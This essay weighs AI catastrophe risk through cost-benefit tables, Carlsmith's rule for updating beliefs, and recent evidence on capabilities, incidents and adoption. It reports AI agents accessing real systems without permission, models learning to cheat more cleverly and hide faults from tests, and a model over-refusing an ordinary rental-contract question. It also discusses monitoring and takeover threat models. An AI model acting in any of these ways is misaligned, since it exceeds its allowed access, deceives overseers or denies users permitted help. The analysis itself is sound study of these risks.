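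Excessive concern could also concentrate power. Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. To enforce the ban, somebody would have to find out who owned large numbers of chips and how they used them. A government with that authority could secretly build the AI it forbade to everyone else, which is close to the seizure of power that Amodei fears. A licence that only the three or four richest companies could afford would also concentrate power, though less severely. These dangers depend more on how a policy works than on how cautious it is. For example, requiring companies to publish their safety tests would give nobody much new power.

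### Which responses are worth their cost?

We can now test some responses against risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. A response passes if the reduction in risk, valued at $10 million a life, is worth more than the response costs the average American. We count only Americans alive today. None of the responses cuts the risk by more than one percentage point, which is about the largest change the method can handle.

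The costs of research and monitoring are invented, and so are all the figures for how much of the risk each response removes. Monitoring means testing advanced models, reporting accidents and tracking the largest data centres, and it costs about $1 billion a year for ten years. The small research programme costs about $3.4 billion a year, and the large one costs ten times as much.

The costs of delay come from Jones's assumptions about what AGI would bring. If AGI raised growth to 10% and did nothing else, his formula implies that a year's delay would cost each person about two thirds of a year's consumption, or $37,000. If AGI also halved the death rate, each person would face an extra 0.5% risk of death from the delay, which adds $50,000 to the cost. The 10% reduction in risk is the rate Bostrom calls moderate.

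| Response | Cost per person | Share of risk removed | Break-even risk | At 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $30 | 1% | 0.03% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Small research programme | $100 | 2% | 0.05% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Large research programme | $1,000 | 5% | 0.2% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| One-year delay, if AGI only raises growth | $37,000 | 10% | 3.7% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
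| One-year delay, if AGI also halves the death rate | $87,000 | 10% | 8.7% | Fail | Fail | Pass, narrowly |

Monitoring and the small research programme are worthwhile at all three levels of risk, so people whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 could still agree on both if they accept the table's optimistic assumptions about what the money achieves. Under Jones's much more pessimistic assumption about the effect of spending, monitoring and both research programmes would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.5%.

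Delay passes only at 10%, and even that result depends on the assumptions. If AGI would end ageing, as Bostrom supposes, a year's delay costs far more than $87,000 and fails. It also fails if only the most careful companies stop, because the risk might then not fall at all. But the table leaves out future generations and everyone outside the United States. Someone who gives weight to future generations could reasonably support a delay at 1%, if researchers would use the time to make AGI safer.

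## How should concern change as evidence comes in?

Delaying AI by a year may not be worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is 1%, but may be if the risk is 10%, so changes in people's estimates matter. Many people became more worried about AI after they tried GPT-4 in 2023. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay from the same year, Carlsmith asks whether that made sense. It did for anyone who hadn't expected AI to get so good so soon. But people who had expected it learned little from GPT-4, and should have been about as worried before its release as after it.

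### Averaging over future opinions

Carlsmith relies on the rule that a consistent reasoner's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Suppose you will test a powerful new AI system next year, and you are equally likely to come away putting the probability of catastrophe at 40% or at 2%. Your probability today should be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2%, or 21%. So if you are sure that encountering advanced AI will make you more worried, you should be more worried now.

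You can still predict which way your opinion will probably move. In Carlsmith's example, somebody in 2023 thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate now is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. That estimate will probably rise by 8 points, but there is a one in five chance that it will fall by 32, so the expected change is zero (0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32).

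A person who breaks the rule will accept bets that they later regret. Suppose they think a frightening GPT-6 would raise their probability of catastrophe only to 20%. They agree that if it arrives, they will charge $30 for a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, since they expect to value the ticket at $20. Then it arrives, their probability rises to 50%, and they have to sell a ticket they now value at $50 for $30. Their beliefs are inconsistent even though nobody could collect on a bet about extinction.

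The rule also limits how likely you can think it is that you'll become much more worried. If your probability is 1%, you can't think there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%, because a larger chance would by itself bring the average above 1%. Carlsmith applies this to Thorstad, who once put the risk at about one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a 0.01% chance of ever meeting evidence that raises it to 0.2%. Someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster should likewise see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%. An estimate of zero can't change. After the news about the Riemann Hypothesis, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming", according to Common Dreams. Taken literally, no evidence could change that belief, though she presumably meant that the chance was very small.

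Carlsmith found he had broken the rule himself. In 2021 he estimated a 65% chance of advanced, goal-directed AI by 2070 and a 5% chance of catastrophe from it. These estimates implied that if he ever faced machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure things would turn out well. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

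Someone who thinks a danger is small should sometimes expect to worry more about it for a while. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their chance of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. So there is an 80% chance that they will find no sign there and raise their estimate to 10%, even though they will probably survive. Similarly, someone who thinks that AGI is likely but probably safe should grow more worried as it approaches.

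This can't explain a large change. If someone in 2023 gave AGI a 50% chance and thought it would carry a 4% risk, their overall estimate was 2%. Becoming certain that AGI will arrive would raise it only to 4%. If they now say 20%, they either have learned something about the danger itself or were wrong before. If they were wrong, Carlsmith advises admitting the mistake rather than holding the new estimate down to make the old one look sensible.

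### Belief without feeling

When someone mentioned AI risk to Carlsmith in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later took the argument seriously, but it still didn't feel real. At first he treated this as a reason for doubt, since a gut feeling can reflect something an argument leaves out.

He came to trust the feeling less because things he had already predicted kept setting it off. In 2023, for example, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated village, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith suddenly felt that he might be living in a simulation himself, although if asked a year earlier, he would have said that such a village was very likely to exist soon. His gut feeling didn't reflect that expectation until he saw a picture of the village. Grace makes the same point with the Second World War, which was abstract in 1935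 only because it hadn't happened yet.

A gut feeling is most useful when it comes from experience of similar cases. A nurse who has seen thousands of patients may sense that one is getting worse before she can say why. Nobody has that kind of experience with AGI, so a feeling that life will go on as usual and a feeling of doom are both weak evidence about what will happen.

The objection to Carlsmith's essay is that it could talk people into fear. They imagine a powerful machine, notice that it would terrify them, and raise their estimate of the risk, although they have learned nothing new about it. Carlsmith sees part of this problem. A person who is afraid of flying knows that they will panic on the plane, but shouldn't conclude today that it is more likely to crash. We should therefore adjust our views now only towards later opinions that we have reason to trust. Carlsmith trusts his future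 opinion about AI because he will have more information by then, though he calls this a judgement call. He also warns that people who tell us to ignore our instincts may be trying to get past a useful defence.

One way to avoid the trap is to ask what we expect to learn, not how we expect to feel. If you can name a fact that would alarm you, such as an AI system hiding its mistakes from its testers, you can estimate how likely you are to discover it and include that in your probability. Fear without such a fact is not a reason to change the probability. Evidence should also be able to lower our concern. Carlsmith says that if he meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should take that as a sign that he worries too much today.

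### Which recent evidence separates the two views?

By Bayes' rule, an observation favours one view over another only if it was more likely under the first. The dramatic view is that AGI could arrive soon, transform the world within years and escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the ordinary view, that AI may improve quickly but society will absorb it over decades and people will stay in charge. Other sceptics, such as Marcus and LeCun, doubt that present methods lead to AGI, so the same evidence can count heavily against their view but hardly at all against Narayanan and Kapoor's.

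Test scores are an example. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI systems into unfamiliar games without telling them the rules. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at the time scored 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the like-for-like version, and 99.9% with extra software OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The dramatic view predicted gains like this, and Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for them. The gains are harder to reconcile with Marcus's argument that neural networks fail in situations unlike their training data, which is roughly what the games test.

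Even so, we should expect some of this pattern whatever is true about AGI. Designers choose tasks that current models fail, so new tests start near zero, and companies then work on the weaknesses the tests reveal. The jump shows how quickly companies can fix a known problem, but it is less informative about weaknesses that nobody has written a test for.

METR's time horizons cover more realistic work, mostly in software. The horizon should keep doubling every few months or speed up if the dramatic view is right, and level off if present methods are nearing their limits. The trend so far favours the dramatic view, but METR can no longer track it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in March. If the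 horizon was 16 hours then, it would have reached 64 hours by November if it doubled every four months, or about 25 hours if progress had slowed to one doubling a year. METR could not distinguish between these outcomes with its current tasks, although they have very different implications.

Revenue might be a second source of evidence. Zvi's list of topics from Christiano's November interview includes "METR says AI progress doubled, so why is revenue growth slowing?" The doubling fits the dramatic view, while the slowing revenue growth fits the ordinary one.

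### A proof that took a day to check

The strongest new evidence about ability is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which has now passed its checks. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later, volunteers certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The certificate doesn't cover the generalised version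 of the hypothesis, which Alpöge also claims to have proved.

Even people close to the work hadn't expected this. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and got only a lesser result. In August the company said it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had thought he would never live to see even a weaker version proved. OpenAI announced a proof of that version in October, and Keating called the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking", as Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) reports.

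The proof is strong evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what it has memorised. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, because a computer can easily check each step of a proof, which makes mathematics more like chess than like most valuable work.

The aftermath even fits the ordinary view. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, but its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether an AI-assisted proof qualifies, and that no human yet fully understands this one.

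Surprises like Keating's are also evidence about forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. AI researchers' median date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between AI Impacts' first survey and its latest. One large revision can be an honest surprise, but if forecasters expect to keep revising in the same direction by similar amounts, they should apply Carlsmith's rule and move further now. Proponents of the dramatic view predicted that experts would be too cautious about what AI can do, so the view deserves some credit. But these errors concern AI's abilities, and it is too early to know whether economists are also underestimating its effect on growth.

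### Incidents and adoption

Several times in 2026, AI agents that companies were testing accessed real computer systems without permission. Those who fear a loss of control had predicted that capable agents would find harmful ways to reach their goals. Those who hold the ordinary view also predict accidents, since companies often make mistakes with new software, but they expect people to notice the accidents and fix the cause.

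According to Christiano and Wiblin, the most serious incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The incident is strong evidence against the claim that AI does only what its makers ask. It is weaker evidence that AI would try to take over, because the two missing features are the ones that would distinguish a takeover from a badly contained test. If such an incident is two or three times as likely when advanced agents tend to seek power as when they don't, someone who gave that tendency a 5% chance should raise their estimate to between 10% and 14%.

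A better test of the two views is how AI behaves after people try to correct it. On the ordinary view, companies should be able to train out a costly fault. Christiano says that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet. If much more capable models still do this after companies have worked hard to fix it, the ordinary view will be hard to defend.

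Adoption has been slower than the test scores might suggest. The share of American firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Half of all firms will use AI in a little under three years if the share keeps growing by the same proportion, or in almost five if it keeps adding four points every eight months. Either would be faster than the spread of electricity, though a firm counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work.

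Narayanan and Kapoor predicted gradual adoption, but so did many people who expect AGI soon. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats AI that arrives only after 2045 as a residual possibility, yet still expects a "diffusion gap", the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. The Census figures are therefore evidence against the view that AI would already have replaced most office workers, but they barely help to decide between the other views. They also have little bearing on a takeover that began inside an AI company, which could happen before most firms had adopted AI.

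### Would decisive evidence come in time?

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, an essay for *TIME* (Irving, 2026). He doesn't claim that the figure is precise, but uses it to convey that several of the most basic debates about AI are still open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

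Irving's position at least fits Carlsmith's rule, since a person who expects no decisive evidence should expect to stay near their present estimate. But open debates don't by themselves justify an estimate of 50%. Suppose survival depends on two independent questions, each as likely to have a good answer as a bad one. The chance of survival is 25% if we need both good answers and 75% if one is enough.

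He gives his reasons in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation. All the evidence about how AI behaves comes from models that are still below human level in many ways, and people can supervise those fairly well. He expects an abrupt change when AI becomes better than its supervisors, and nobody has data from after that point. He saw a small version of this at DeepMind around 2022. His team had trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

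The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models should be better at applying a rule to a new situation. Irving replied that a current Claude model had refused to answer a question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. His example shows that models still misjudge unfamiliar cases, but excessive caution is a very different error from seizing power.

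Irving also disagrees with some researchers who think AI won't learn to pursue a takeover that would need years, because companies train it on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month. He argues that a plan lasting years may consist of steps that each take less than a week. If he is right, METR's horizons could make AI look safer than it is.

Even if a superhuman system explains its work and a second system looks for errors, we may not be able to tell whether the work is right. Researchers tested this approach with people by having two debaters argue about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who hadn't seen the background. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, which left the judge with a plausible case and no rebuttal. Irving says nobody has a good solution. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because Lean can check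 17 million lines that no human has understood, but no such program exists for arguments about whether an AI system is safe.

Irving thinks we can learn something in advance. Companies study the most advanced models they have. Other researchers can design small experiments around an obstacle they expect with superhuman AI, or model such a system mathematically and prove whether a method of supervision would work. He co-founded a research organisation, Resolution, to do this. The results could show that a particular plan would fail, which may be easier than showing that one would succeed.

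Arguing that reassuring evidence can't be trusted is risky. Carlsmith recalls hearing someone who worried about AI say they would accept evidence as a reason for more concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for less. That breaks the rule that if bad behaviour by an AI should make us more worried, good behaviour must make us at least slightly less worried.

Passing a safety test may reduce concern only slightly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. A safe system passes its tests 99% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 90% of the time because it can often hide its faults. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to 9.2%. If it fails, the chance rises to 53%. A pass is so much more likely that the average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 10%. It may therefore be reasonable to react much more strongly to a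 failure than to a pass.

Evidence also has to reach the public. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that agents at one company were getting loose in May, but that the company didn't give even a partial account until the end of July. They are campaigners with a strong view of what the incidents mean, but if their dates are right, outsiders waited more than two months for that account. According to Zvi, Christiano thinks that in a fast intelligence explosion, even the companies' own risk assessments would probably not detect the trouble until it was too late.

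### What should raise or lower concern?

One partial remedy is to decide what would change our minds before we know which way the evidence will go. Each row of the table lists a result that would raise concern and one that would lower it, because an observation that would raise concern however it turned out would not be evidence.

| What to watch | More concern if | Less concern if |
|---|---|---|
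| Long projects | AI reliably finishes projects that take people months | Progress stalls for a year or more on tests hard enough to detect it |
| Speed of AI research | Progress accelerates sharply without a matching rise in computing power | Companies automate most of their research and progress keeps its old pace |
| Work that is slow to check | AI produces effective medicines or capable household robots years early | Its great successes stay in mathematics, programming and games |
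| Attempts to correct AI | Models trained not to cheat learn to hide it | Cheating also falls when models can't tell that it is a test |
| Incidents | Agents treat people as obstacles, or keep resources after their task ends | Far more capable agents do real work for years, under independent monitoring, without doing so |
| Methods of supervision | Researchers prove that a method companies rely on fails for stronger systems | Researchers find one that works even when nobody can locate the flaw in an argument |
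| Adoption | Firms let AI run whole departments unsupervised | Even new firms with no old habits keep people in charge |
| Response to warnings | Serious incidents change nothing | Companies stop, and outside inspectors confirm the repair |

Effective new medicines would be wonderful, so that row measures how fast AI could change the world, not how much harm it might do. If AI transformed medicine and every attempt to correct the AI worked, we should expect a more dramatic future but fear it less.

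AI progress could plausibly stall. *My AI Opinions* suggests that AI might fail to learn continuously from experience because written notes are a poor substitute for memory, or that a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress more than its author expects.

Predictions with dates are especially useful because they can fail. Christiano thinks that if nobody slows AI development, there is a one in three chance that by about November 2027 AI will be powerful enough to overthrow a government. Suppose you think his view is as likely to be right as the view that this is practically impossible. If the date passes without a slowdown or such a system, your confidence in his view should fall only from 50% to 40%, because he also thought this was the more likely result.
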